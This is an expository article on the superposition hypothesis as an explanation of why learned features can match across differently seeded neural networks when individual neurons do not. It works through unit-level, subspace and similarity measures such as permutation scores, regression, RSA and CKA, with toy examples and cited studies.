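# Superposition as an explanation of why features can match across training runs when neurons do not

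## Neurons, features and three ways two networks can match

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, using weights that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. If two networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting weights, they usually end up nearly equally accurate. But few of the individual parts of one network have a match in the other.

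Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five replications of the language model GPT2-medium, each trained from a different random start. Of the 98,304 neurons in one of them, only 1,253, a little over 1%, had close partners in the other four by their criterion. In the smaller GPT2-small, the share was about 4%. The share seems to be small in larger models too. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that as models grow, the number of matched neurons rises but their share of all neurons falls. However, they compared different model families, not different random starts of one model.

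Superposition is one proposed explanation of why features can match across training runs when neurons do not. On this account, a layer stores more properties of the input than it has neurons, so each neuron carries a mixture of them, and the random initial weights determine which mixture. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on what it means for two networks to have "the same parts", because they can match in one sense but not in another.

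### Neurons, features and seeds

A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, the list of numbers the layer outputs for a given input. Researchers usually measure it after an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In image networks, a whole channel counts as one neuron because it applies the same filter at every position in the image. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, especially the initial weights.

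Comparing neurons across networks makes sense only where the architecture gives neurons a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. If all of them are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow undo the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before but its coordinates are completely different. There would be no reason to expect those coordinates to agree between two seeds. A ReLU mostly removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately, and the paper calls such axes privileged. The neurons can still be reordered (and rescaled), so a fair comparison has to allow any reordering.

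"Feature" is harder to define, and Elhage and colleagues consider several working definitions without fully committing to any. Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout or text being in French, whose strength the layer encodes along one direction of its activation space. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) write this for a whole set of inputs as Y = ZA in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Z holds the value of each of F features on each input, Y holds the activation of each of N neurons on each input, and A, the mixing matrix, has F rows and N columns. Each row of A is the direction of one feature, and each column lists how strongly each feature contributes to one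 neuron.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, so its column has a single large entry. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Superposition occurs when F exceeds N. A space of N dimensions has room for at most N mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and reading one of them also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic even though the features don't overlap.

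### Why sparse features can share a neuron

Interference causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and one neuron, which may take negative values, has to represent both. The neuron stores the first feature minus the second, so the first alone gives +1 and the second alone gives −1. A ReLU decoder takes the positive part as the first feature and the magnitude of the negative part as the second. This is correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and the neuron is at 0, so the decoder gets both features wrong. That happens with probability p², and each wrong feature adds a squared error of 1, so the expected squared error is 2p².

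The alternative is to reserve the neuron for one feature and report the other as always absent, which gives an expected error of p. If each feature is present on one input in twenty, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with a reserved neuron. (Guessing the dropped feature's average instead of zero only lowers the second error to 0.0475.) Sharing has the lower expected error whenever p is below one half.

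The ReLU matters here. The best linear reader recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in small networks trained on synthetic data. When a network had two dimensions for five dense features, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. Networks trained on sparse features stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

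### Three kinds of match

Two layers have a unit-level match if each neuron of one correlates strongly with a single neuron of the other. They have a subspace match if a linear combination of one layer's neurons predicts each neuron of the other. They have a feature-set match if both encode the same features, regardless of which neurons carry them.

If every neuron in each of two layers has a match in the other, the layers' subspaces also match. If the subspaces match in both directions, any feature that one layer encodes linearly is also encoded by the other. Neither implication holds in reverse. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) separates what a network represents from how its neurons encode it, and proves that a linear-map score depends on both. A low score therefore does not by itself show that the features differ. Researchers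 cannot check the features directly, because the matrix Z is unknown for real networks. They estimate it, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Unit-level and subspace match, by contrast, can be computed from activations alone.

### Measuring a unit-level match

To compare two networks, A and B, we can run both on the same inputs and record every neuron's activation. We then compute the Pearson correlation r, which ignores differences of scale, between each neuron in A and each neuron in B over those inputs. These correlations form a table with a row for each neuron in A and a column for each neuron in B.

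There are two common ways to choose partners from the table. Semi-matching gives each neuron of A its best partner in B, even if several neurons of A end up with the same one. One-to-one matching uses every neuron of B exactly once and looks for the pairing with the highest total correlation. Averaging over that pairing gives the permutation score:

score = (1/N) × the maximum, over all pairings π, of the sum of r(i, π(i)) for i = 1 to N

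Finding the best pairing is a standard assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly without trying every pairing. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), for example, uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the dimensions of representations from language and image models.

A raw correlation needs a baseline, because the best match among several thousand candidates will be fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues computed one by multiplying the other network's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the axes away from the neurons, and finding the best correlation again. They counted a neuron as universal only if its best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the other four models.

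Whether neurons appear to match across training runs can depend on the baseline. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image classifiers trained from different seeds align better on their neuron axes than on rotated axes, and that the alignment falls gradually as the rotation grows. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compares trained networks with untrained ones instead, and reports that two random networks had a higher best-pairing correlation than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. These results are compatible, because trained neurons can resemble each other more than arbitrary directions in the same layers do, but less than the neurons of two untrained networks do.

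### Measuring a subspace match

This section uses "subspace" as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) define it in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. For a fixed set of d inputs, a neuron's activity vector is the list of its d outputs, one per input. The subspace of a group of neurons is the span of their activity vectors, meaning every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. Two groups match exactly if their spans are equal. They match to within ε if each neuron's activity vector is no further from the other group's span than ε times the vector's own length, which leaves at most a fraction ε² of its squared length unexplained.

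This subspace lies in a space with one axis per input, rather than in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. The comparison needs a space common to both networks, and they share inputs but not neurons. It is natural to compare spans because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of neurons. If the spans are equal, every weighted sum available in one network is available in the other.

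The smallest case in which the measures disagree has two neurons in each network. Network A's neurons have activity vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) over four inputs. Network B's neurons are the sum and difference of these, (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The spans are identical, and a linear map converts either network's activity into the other's without error. Yet no neuron of B correlates with any neuron of A at more than 0.71, and the permutation score is also 0.71. If A has sixteen uncorrelated neurons and each neuron of B mixes all of them with weights of equal size, every correlation can fall to 0.25 in size while the linear map stays exact.

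In practice, researchers use least squares to fit a weighted sum of A's neurons to each neuron of B, then report the share of variance explained. The fit should run in both directions, since a richer layer may predict a poorer one but not the reverse. It also needs many more inputs than neurons, because with only as many inputs as neurons, the activity vectors will normally span the whole space and any two layers will match. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) puts the best pairing and the linear map in the same family of measures. Both find the transformation that brings one layer closest to the other, but a pairing permits only reordering, so an unrestricted linear fit can never do worse on the data used to fit it.

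### The origin of the observation

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made the comparison that the later work builds on in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network modelled closely on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, each from a different random initialisation. The copies' top-ranked labels were correct for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the ImageNet validation images. In the original AlexNet, some layers took input from only half of the previous layer because the model had to fit on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping of neurons would come from training.

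They first paired neurons within the same layer by their correlation over the whole validation set. In the first convolutional layer, conv1, correlations between best partners ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Pairing by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, changed little, with seven of the eight best conv1 pairs staying the same.

They then fitted a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. The aim was to learn how many neurons of one network it takes to predict a neuron of the other. Their figures by layer were:

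| Layer | Neurons | No partner above r = 0.5 | Map error, no penalty | Lowest map error at any penalty | Map error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a map that used an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction reached an error of 0.235. In conv2, a map that used an average of 2.5 neurons did nearly as well as one that could use all 256. Li and colleagues concluded that the code in these layers is partly local, with one neuron representing one feature, and partly "slightly distributed" over small groups of neurons.

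The remaining method, spectral clustering, sorted the neurons of both networks into shared groups by their correlations. In conv2, one group contained four neurons from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. Unequal groups like this could plausibly explain why one-to-one pairing sometimes does much worse than semi-matching. If six neurons in one network respond to faces and only five do in the other, one of the six has no face neuron to pair with.

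Li and colleagues concluded that neurons span low-dimensional subspaces which several networks share, but that the individual neurons spanning them differ from network to network. This would be a subspace match without a unit-level match. The evidence for it is decent in conv1, weaker in conv2 and thin in deeper layers. In conv5, the unpenalised map did no better than the one with the strongest penalty, which should have hardly any weights. This may be partly due to the fitting, since in every layer a light penalty gave a lower error than none, which suggests that the unpenalised maps had either not converged or overfitted. Li and colleagues said that they did not fully understand the poor results in the deeper layers and left those layers out of the rest of the analysis. Wang and colleagues later found low subspace matches in most convolutional layers.

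The study is now dated, both in the networks it used and in the explanations it considered. Papers such as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still credit *Convergent Learning* with the linear-regression measure. But it appeared seven years before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks, and it did not consider that a layer might have more features than neurons. It explained an unmatched neuron as one that had learned something rare or one whose job was spread over a small group. Li and colleagues knew of neurons that fire for both wheels and faces, but they left for future work whether networks learn such neurons consistently because they help or whether they are just noisy features from local optima.

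## The argument, premise by premise

If superposition produces neurons that fire for unrelated things such as wheels and faces, a second network will mostly not form the same odd combinations, even if it has learned exactly the same features. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Two networks that differ only in their seed encode largely the same features, each along a direction of activation space.
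2. There are more features than neurons.
3. So some neurons must carry mixtures of features.
4. Many different mixtures would serve the task about equally well.
5. The seed determines which of these mixtures a network ends up with, and different seeds usually lead to different ones.

If all this is right, the neurons of the two networks will disagree while their features agree.

The claim that some neurons must carry mixtures of features follows logically from the two claims before it. The other premises are empirical claims about trained networks, and any of them could be false. If the premises hold, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic, although the usual derivation also assumes that features are uncorrelated with each other.

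### What counting proves

If each neuron carried at most one feature, N neurons could carry at most N features. A layer of N neurons that encodes more than N features must therefore have at least one neuron that carries more than one.

This result is weak because counting alone would allow 99 of 100 neurons to carry one feature each while the last carried all the rest. Such a layer would be of little use, because a feature can only push a neuron up or down, and two features that push the same neuron the same way look alike. But even if no neuron carries more than two features, only F − N neurons have to be mixed. A layer with 100 neurons and 110 features could keep 90 neurons pure, and it would take 200 features to force all 100 to be mixed.

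Gurnee and colleagues found close matches across training runs for only about 1% of the neurons in GPT2-medium. For superposition to explain most of the other 99%, either the layers must have far more features than neurons or the networks must mix features more than they need to.

### The empirical premises

The claim that both networks encode the same features is a premise of the argument and also half of its conclusion. The argument therefore cannot show that the features agree. It shows how neurons could disagree if the features did agree. Two networks that had learned entirely different features would have unmatched neurons as well, so a low unit-level match is no evidence for shared features, and that evidence has to come from somewhere else. (There is also some doubt about whether a network has one definite set of features at all.)

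Under this premise, each feature also has a direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation and directions are the natural format for them. The features can still be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input.

Nobody can count the features of a real network, so the argument that they outnumber the neurons is indirect. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whom the training text presumably mentions far less than once in a million tokens. If each such person is a feature, the features must be very numerous and extremely sparse. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) go further in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, writing that there is ample evidence that networks linearly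 represent more concepts than they have neurons.

The claim that many mixtures are equally good is about the task, and it is separate from the claim that the seed picks one of them, which is about training. Even if many mixtures were equally good, training might reach the same one from almost any starting point, and the mixed neurons would then match. Conversely, if one mixture were much better than the others, different seeds could still lead to different mixtures because some networks got stuck in worse ones. But then we would expect the networks to differ in accuracy, and usually they hardly do.

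Liu and colleagues call different mixing "inevitable given different initializations or training runs" in their introduction, but in their limitations section they treat it as an assumption that needs testing and offer some neuroscientific evidence against it. Face-selective cells and some cells in the early visual cortex have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and even species, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons.

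The more cautious version has more merit, because the counting argument does not establish that different mixtures are inevitable. Longon and colleagues likewise say that different mixtures seem to occur in toy models, but that it is unclear whether they also occur in full-scale networks or brains.

### Who made the argument

The argument draws on older ideas. Elhage and colleagues trace superposition in artificial networks back to work by Arora and colleagues, which suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors for those meanings. Meanwhile, researchers studying individual neurons kept finding ones that respond to unrelated inputs. A natural guess was that the activity of other neurons resolves the ambiguity, and this guess eventually became the superposition hypothesis.

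In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether polysemantic neurons should group the same features together in different models. They pointed out that if the groupings were random, we could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models. They also gave a reason to doubt the argument's last step, which was that the groupings in their toy models depended strongly on which features tend to occur together.

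Two years later, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same reasoning in reverse. They hypothesised that neurons that recur across seeds are more likely to be monosemantic, and hoped that counting them would roughly estimate how many neurons are independently meaningful.

Longon and colleagues combined these ideas in 2025. They hypothesised that models can represent the same features in different "superposition arrangements", and derived how this affects the permutation score. They published the work in the proceedings of the UniReps workshop in 2026. That year, Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to other common similarity measures, including linear regression.

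### How mixing lowers the permutation score

The derivation starts from Y = ZA for each network's neuron activations Y, with the same feature values Z but different mixing matrices A_a and A_b. The activation of neuron i in network a is therefore a sum of the features weighted by column i of A_a, and the activation of neuron j in network b is a sum of the same features weighted by column j of A_b.

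The covariance of two weighted sums has one term for every pair of features, which is the product of their two weights and the covariance between the features. If the features are uncorrelated, every term that involves two different features is zero. If the features also have equal variance, the remaining terms share a common factor, which cancels when we divide by the standard deviations of the two neurons. What remains is

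r(i, j) = (column i of A_a · column j of A_b) / (product of the two columns' lengths)

This is the cosine of the angle between the columns. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so we can rescale every column to length 1. The table of correlations is then the N × N matrix G = A_aᵀA_b, and the best pairing of its rows with its columns gives the permutation score.

The score no longer depends on the feature values, so two networks with identical features can get a high or low score depending only on how they mix them. Since no cosine is greater than 1, the score is 1 only if every column of A_a points in the same direction as its partner in A_b.

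Longon and colleagues say that the score is 1 if the columns are the same up to reordering and sign flips. Reordering doesn't change the score, but sign flips can lower it because the formula uses signed correlations. Suppose network a has two uncorrelated neurons, and network b is an exact copy except that one neuron's sign is reversed. Pairing each neuron with its copy gives correlations of 1 and −1, and swapping the partners gives 0 and 0, so the score is 0 either way. Taking absolute values would fix this, but the signed version is better for neurons measured after a ReLU. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a neuron and its negative are not interchangeable.

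The argument also depends on assuming that features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and real features probably satisfy neither assumption. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, a neuron that carries only one of them and a neuron that carries only the other also correlate at 0.8, despite having no feature in common. Unequal variances can hide a difference in mixing. For example, one neuron might carry feature 1 minus feature 2, and its partner feature 1 minus feature 3, where each feature is either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is present on one input in twenty and the others on one in a thousand, the neurons correlate at about 0.98, because nearly all their variance comes from feature 1. In both examples, the neurons' activations are more alike than the mixtures of features they carry. Liu and colleagues, who make the same assumptions, acknowledge that real features occur together,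 but expect their qualitative conclusions to hold anyway.

With the formula in hand, we can work out how much a given amount of mixing costs. Let one neuron carry a single feature and let its partner carry an equal mixture of n features, including that one. The pure neuron's column has a single 1. The mixed neuron's column has n entries of 1/√n, since its length must be 1. Their product is 1/√n:

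| Features in the mixed neuron | Correlation with a pure neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 |

The pure neuron accounts for one of n equal parts of the mixed neuron's variance, so the squared correlation is 1/n. With a mixture of four features, the correlation would be 0.5, already too low to pass the test that Gurnee and colleagues used, which requires a correlation more than 0.5 above a baseline.

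Longon and colleagues give an example with three features, in which network a has a separate neuron for every feature. It therefore has as many neurons as features and is not in superposition. When both neurons are mixed, the correlation can be lower still. If each neuron carries n features with equal weights and they share s of them with the same signs, the correlation is s/n. Two neurons that each mix three features and share one therefore correlate at 0.33. If both networks spread all F of their features randomly over all their neurons, a typical correlation is about 1/√F in size, or 0.03 for a thousand features.

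### Four features in two neurons

A low score is interesting only if the networks still represent the features. The smallest convenient example has four features, z1 to z4, and two neurons in each network. The features are independent, have equal variance, are never negative and are zero on most inputs.

Network a has neurons z1 − z2 and z3 − z4. Network b has neurons z1 − z3 and z2 − z4. The neurons themselves are linear and can take negative values, and the ReLU comes afterwards, in the readout. The mixing matrices, before rescaling, are:

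| Feature | a, neuron 1 | a, neuron 2 | b, neuron 1 | b, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| z4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Every column has length √2, so each correlation is the product of two columns divided by 2. Neuron 1 of a and neuron 1 of b share only z1, with the same sign, which gives 0.5. Neuron 1 of a and neuron 2 of b share only z2, with opposite signs, which gives −0.5. The full table is:

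| | b, neuron 1 | b, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, neuron 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a, neuron 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

There are two possible pairings. Pairing the neurons in order gives an average of 0.5, and swapping them gives −0.5, so the permutation score is 0.5. (The features need not be strictly independent. If they never occur together and are equally common, the correlations come out the same.)

Now suppose that one feature is active, with strength x. The neurons then take these values:

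| Active feature | Network a | Network b |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | (x, 0) | (x, 0) |
| z2 | (−x, 0) | (0, x) |
| z3 | (0, x) | (−x, 0) |
| z4 | (0, −x) | (0, −x) |

In each network, the four features produce four different patterns, and a later layer can recover each feature at its exact strength with one ReLU. In network a, ReLU(neuron 1) gives z1, ReLU(−neuron 1) gives z2, and the second neuron gives z3 and z4 in the same way. In network b, the first neuron gives z1 and z3, and the second gives z2 and z4. The feature sets therefore match completely, but the unit score is only 0.5. Rotated axes alone can't explain this difference, because no linear map converts one network's activations exactly into the other's.

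The networks do fail on different inputs. If z1 and z2 are active with equal strength, they cancel in network a, which detects neither, while network b recovers both correctly. Network b fails instead when z1 and z3 are active with equal strength. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present on one input in twenty, at most one is active on 98.6% of inputs. Each neuron then works like the shared neuron in Shi and colleagues' example, so both networks have the same expected error.

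Many mixtures are equally good in this example. The layer assigns the four features to four slots, which are the positive and negative sides of the two neurons. There are 24 ways to do this, and all have the same expected error if the features are independent and equally common. Compared with network a, 2 of the 24 have a permutation score of 1, 6 have a score of 0.5, 14 have a score of 0, and 2 have a score of −0.5. If all 24 were equally likely across seeds, the average score would be about 0.17. Experiments would have to show whether they are close to equally likely in trained networks. The expected errors would no longer all be equal if, for example, z1 and z2 often occurred together, because network a would then make more errors than network b.

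### Mixtures that lose features

Longon and colleagues illustrate the same effect with shifted pairs. One network groups its features into neurons as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each neuron shares one of its two features with its best match in the other network, and the two neurons correlate at 0.5 if the features in each pair have equal weights.

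This example shows how the score can fall, but it does not show that the two networks encode the same features. A neuron that carries z1 + z2 has the same activation whether feature 1 or feature 2 is present. If neither feature enters any other neuron, nothing later in the network can distinguish them. The first network can distinguish feature 2 from feature 3 but not from feature 1, and the second can distinguish it from feature 1 but not from feature 3. They have kept different information, so a good measure should give a lower score. Unequal weights, such as z1 + 2·z2, would help if every feature were either fully present or absent. But if features vary in strength, a strong feature 1 could still produce the same activation as a weak feature 2.

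The four-feature example avoids this by using opposite signs, which works only because its features cannot be negative. If they could, z2 at −1 would look exactly like z1 at +1.

Larger networks can also spread each feature over several neurons in a distinctive pattern. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which the features can be recovered. The mixing matrix has to approximately preserve the distances between sparse inputs, a condition called the restricted isometry property. If two networks mix the same features in ways that satisfy this condition, an exact recovery method gets the same features from both, and Longon and colleagues point out that the permutation score of the recovered features is then 1. According to Liu and colleagues, random mixtures satisfy the condition with high probability if the number of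 neurons is on the order of k ln(F/k), where F is the number of features and k is the largest number active at once. For a thousand features with at most five active, k ln(F/k) is about 26, and the number of neurons needed is some constant multiple of this.

These results show that a layer can hold many more features than neurons without losing any, and that many different mixtures can do this, but not that a network can use all of those features. In sparse recovery, the mixing matrix is normally assumed to be known and any necessary computation is allowed, whereas the next layer of a network can apply only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about their toy networks, which solve much the same problem as compressed sensing but with far less powerful methods.

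## Whether the subspaces match too

If two networks mix the same features differently, a linear map can convert one mixture into the other, provided each layer has as many neurons as features and no neuron is redundant. The individual neurons would then differ, but the subspaces they span would match, which is roughly what Li and colleagues concluded in 2015. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so there may be no such map and the subspaces may not match.

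Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the F features, so any linear combination of neurons is also a weighted sum of those features. The combinations of N neurons span at most an N-dimensional subspace of the F-dimensional space of possible weights. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can convert one layer's activity into the other's without error only if both layers have the same subspace.

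With 100 features and 100 neurons, each layer's subspace is the whole feature space, so two layers have the same subspace however their neurons mix the features. With 1,000 features, each layer has a 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space, and two such subspaces need not coincide. So having fewer neurons than features, which is supposed to explain why neurons don't match across runs, also removes the guarantee that the subspaces match.

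### Three features, one slice

The subspaces can still match. Suppose that two neurons carry three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. As in the four-feature example, the features are independent, have equal variance and are never negative, and the neurons are linear. Network b has the same arrangement as network a, rotated by 45 degrees:

| Feature | a, neuron 1 | a, neuron 2 | b, neuron 1 | b, neuron 2 |
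|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| z2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| z3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only z1 is active, with strength x, the dot product is x for z1's direction and −x/2 for the other two, which the ReLU turns into zero. The same holds for z2 and z3. A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so the two networks also make identical errors when several features are active.

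A linear map predicts b's neurons exactly from a's. Neuron 1 of b is 0.71 times the difference of a's two neurons, and neuron 2 of b is 0.71 times their sum. But no correlation between a neuron of a and a neuron of b exceeds 0.71, and the permutation score is also 0.71.

The map is exact because the weights in every column add up to zero. Both layers have the same slice, the plane of all weights that add up to zero. A linear reader can get z1 − z2 from either layer, but not z1 + z2 + z3.

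The common claim predicts this pattern, but superposition isn't really responsible for it. Rotating two features in two linear neurons by 45 degrees would lower the permutation score by as much. The example shows that layers in superposition can have matching subspaces, but not that they usually do.

### Four features, two slices

In the four-feature example, network a has neurons z1 − z2 and z3 − z4, and network b has z1 − z3 and z2 − z4. Every correlation between a neuron of a and a neuron of b is 0.5 or −0.5. Since a's neurons are uncorrelated with each other, the shares of variance they explain add up, so R² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each neuron of b. A linear map from a to b therefore explains half the variance, which here equals N/F, even though the networks share every feature.

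One dimension of each layer matches perfectly, and the other has no counterpart. The slices are two planes in a four-dimensional space, and they meet in the line spanned by z1 − z2 − z3 + z4, which is the difference between the two neurons in each network. The sum of a's neurons is z1 − z2 + z3 − z4, and no linear combination of b's neurons correlates with it.

A nonlinear map does much better. When at most one feature is active, these formulas convert a's activity into b's exactly:

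b, neuron 1 = ReLU(a, neuron 1) − ReLU(a, neuron 2)

b, neuron 2 = ReLU(−a, neuron 1) − ReLU(−a, neuron 2)

The ReLUs first recover the four features, and the subtractions then mix them the way b does. Only the recovery needs a nonlinearity, because, as Longon and colleagues point out, a linear map can remix features into any other layer's neurons once it has the features.

This kind of failure occurs in 16 of the 24 possible arrangements, where R² is 0.5. The other 8 put the same features on opposite sides of a neuron as network a does, so they have the same slice as a and R² is 1. If all 24 were equally likely, the average R² would be 0.67, compared with an average permutation score of about 0.17. A linear map therefore undoes much of the scrambling in this example, but not all of it.

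### Similarity between inputs

Two other popular measures compare layers without a linear map. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes how similar one layer's activations are for each pair of inputs, for example as the dot product of the two activation vectors. It does the same for the other layer, then correlates the two lists of similarities.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), for comparing networks. In its linear form, after subtracting each neuron's mean, it is

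CKA = ‖Y_aᵀY_b‖² / (‖Y_aᵀY_a‖ × ‖Y_bᵀY_b‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of a and every neuron of b, and the denominator scales the result so that identical layers score 1. Rotating a layer's axes changes neither linear CKA nor RSA based on dot products, so we might hope that they are also indifferent to how a layer mixes its features.

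Liu and colleagues proved that they are not. Let S = AAᵀ be a layer's Gram matrix, an F × F table holding the dot product of every pair of feature directions. If two inputs have feature values z and z′, written as rows, their activation vectors are zA and z′A, and the dot product of these is zSz′ᵀ. The layer's geometry therefore enters every similarity between inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, then with many inputs both RSA and linear CKA approach

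score = Tr(S_a S_b) / √(Tr(S_a²) × Tr(S_b²))

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers, and it no longer contains the feature values.

In the three-feature example, rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the score is 1. In the four-feature example, both Gram matrices have four 1s on the diagonal. Network a's matrix also has −1 for the pairs (z1, z2) and (z3, z4), and network b's has −1 for (z1, z3) and (z2, z4). Each −1 appears twice because the matrices are symmetric. Only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both matrices, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5, the same as R².

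### Independent random mixtures

The typical score depends on how the two mixtures are related. Liu and colleagues calculate it for unrelated mixtures. If every entry of both mixing matrices is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected RSA or CKA score is about N/(N + F + 1), or roughly N/F when there are far fewer neurons than features.

Linear regression follows a similar rule for a simple geometric reason. A random direction in F dimensions has, on average, a fraction N/F of its squared length inside any fixed N-dimensional slice. The neurons of one layer can thus explain about N/F of the variance of the other's. For two layers that hold the same 1,000 features, this gives:

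| Neurons in each layer | Expected R² | Expected linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the layers are not in superposition and a linear map between them is exact, yet CKA is only 0.5. Random mixing stretches some directions and shrinks others. This lowers CKA, but regression can undo it.

Liu and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs. They kept the k strongest features in each input and set the rest to zero, with k ranging from 2 to 64. They varied the number of neurons from 0.2 to 5 times k ln(F/k), the scale at which exact recovery by compressed sensing starts to become possible, and averaged over 200 pairs of random mixtures at each size. The simulated scores closely followed the predictions for RSA, regression and CKA, and rose steadily with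 the number of neurons.

The CKA score can be very low even where the features should be recoverable. With two active features per input, five times k ln(F/k) is about 62 neurons, and the expected score at that size is only 0.06. With 64 active features, five times k ln(F/k) is about 880 neurons, and the expected score is 0.47.

These simulations are good evidence that the algebra is right, but not much evidence about trained networks. Liu and colleagues made the mixtures independent, which they describe as a worst case for similarity scores. When they instead trained the mixtures from different seeds so that a decoder could recover the features, the regression score still fell as they reduced the number of neurons. This makes the result more credible, but the features were still synthetic.

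### Pairs that share less and score higher

Liu and colleagues also simulated pairs of layers with 1,000 features each, where the two layers shared between 700 and all 1,000 features. The first layer always had three times k ln(F/k) neurons, where F is now the 1,000 features of one layer, and the second had between one and three times k ln(F/k). Some pairs that shared fewer features got higher CKA scores than pairs with identical features.

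We can reproduce this with the formula for random mixtures. When the layers hold equally many features, the expected score is the score for identical features multiplied by the fraction they share. Suppose about 50 of each layer's features are active per input, so that k ln(F/k) is about 150. Then:

| Features in common | Neurons in first layer | Neurons in second layer | Expected linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
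| 1,000 of 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 0.20 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0.22 |

The second pair scores higher because its second layer is less compressed, which raises the score more than the 300 features unique to each layer lower it.

This "rank inversion" matters a great deal for comparisons across layers, widths or architectures. It matters less when the networks differ only in their seeds, because if the numbers of neurons and features are fixed, the expected score still rises in proportion to the number of shared features.

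Kornblith and colleagues found that widening their image networks made networks from different seeds more similar, with linear CKA approaching 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of trend may reflect weaker compression in larger models. Weaker compression could plausibly explain why similarity rises with width, but independent random mixtures of equally strong features could not easily produce scores so close to 1. By the formula above, even a score of 0.9 would require about nine times as many neurons as features. So in the widest networks, either there was little superposition, the mixtures were related, or a few strong features dominated the score.

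### Correlated and unequally strong features

The N/F rule assumes that the mixtures are independent and that the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. Liu and colleagues allow that networks with the same architecture and training may have related mixtures. If they do, their slices would overlap more than random ones and their scores would be higher.

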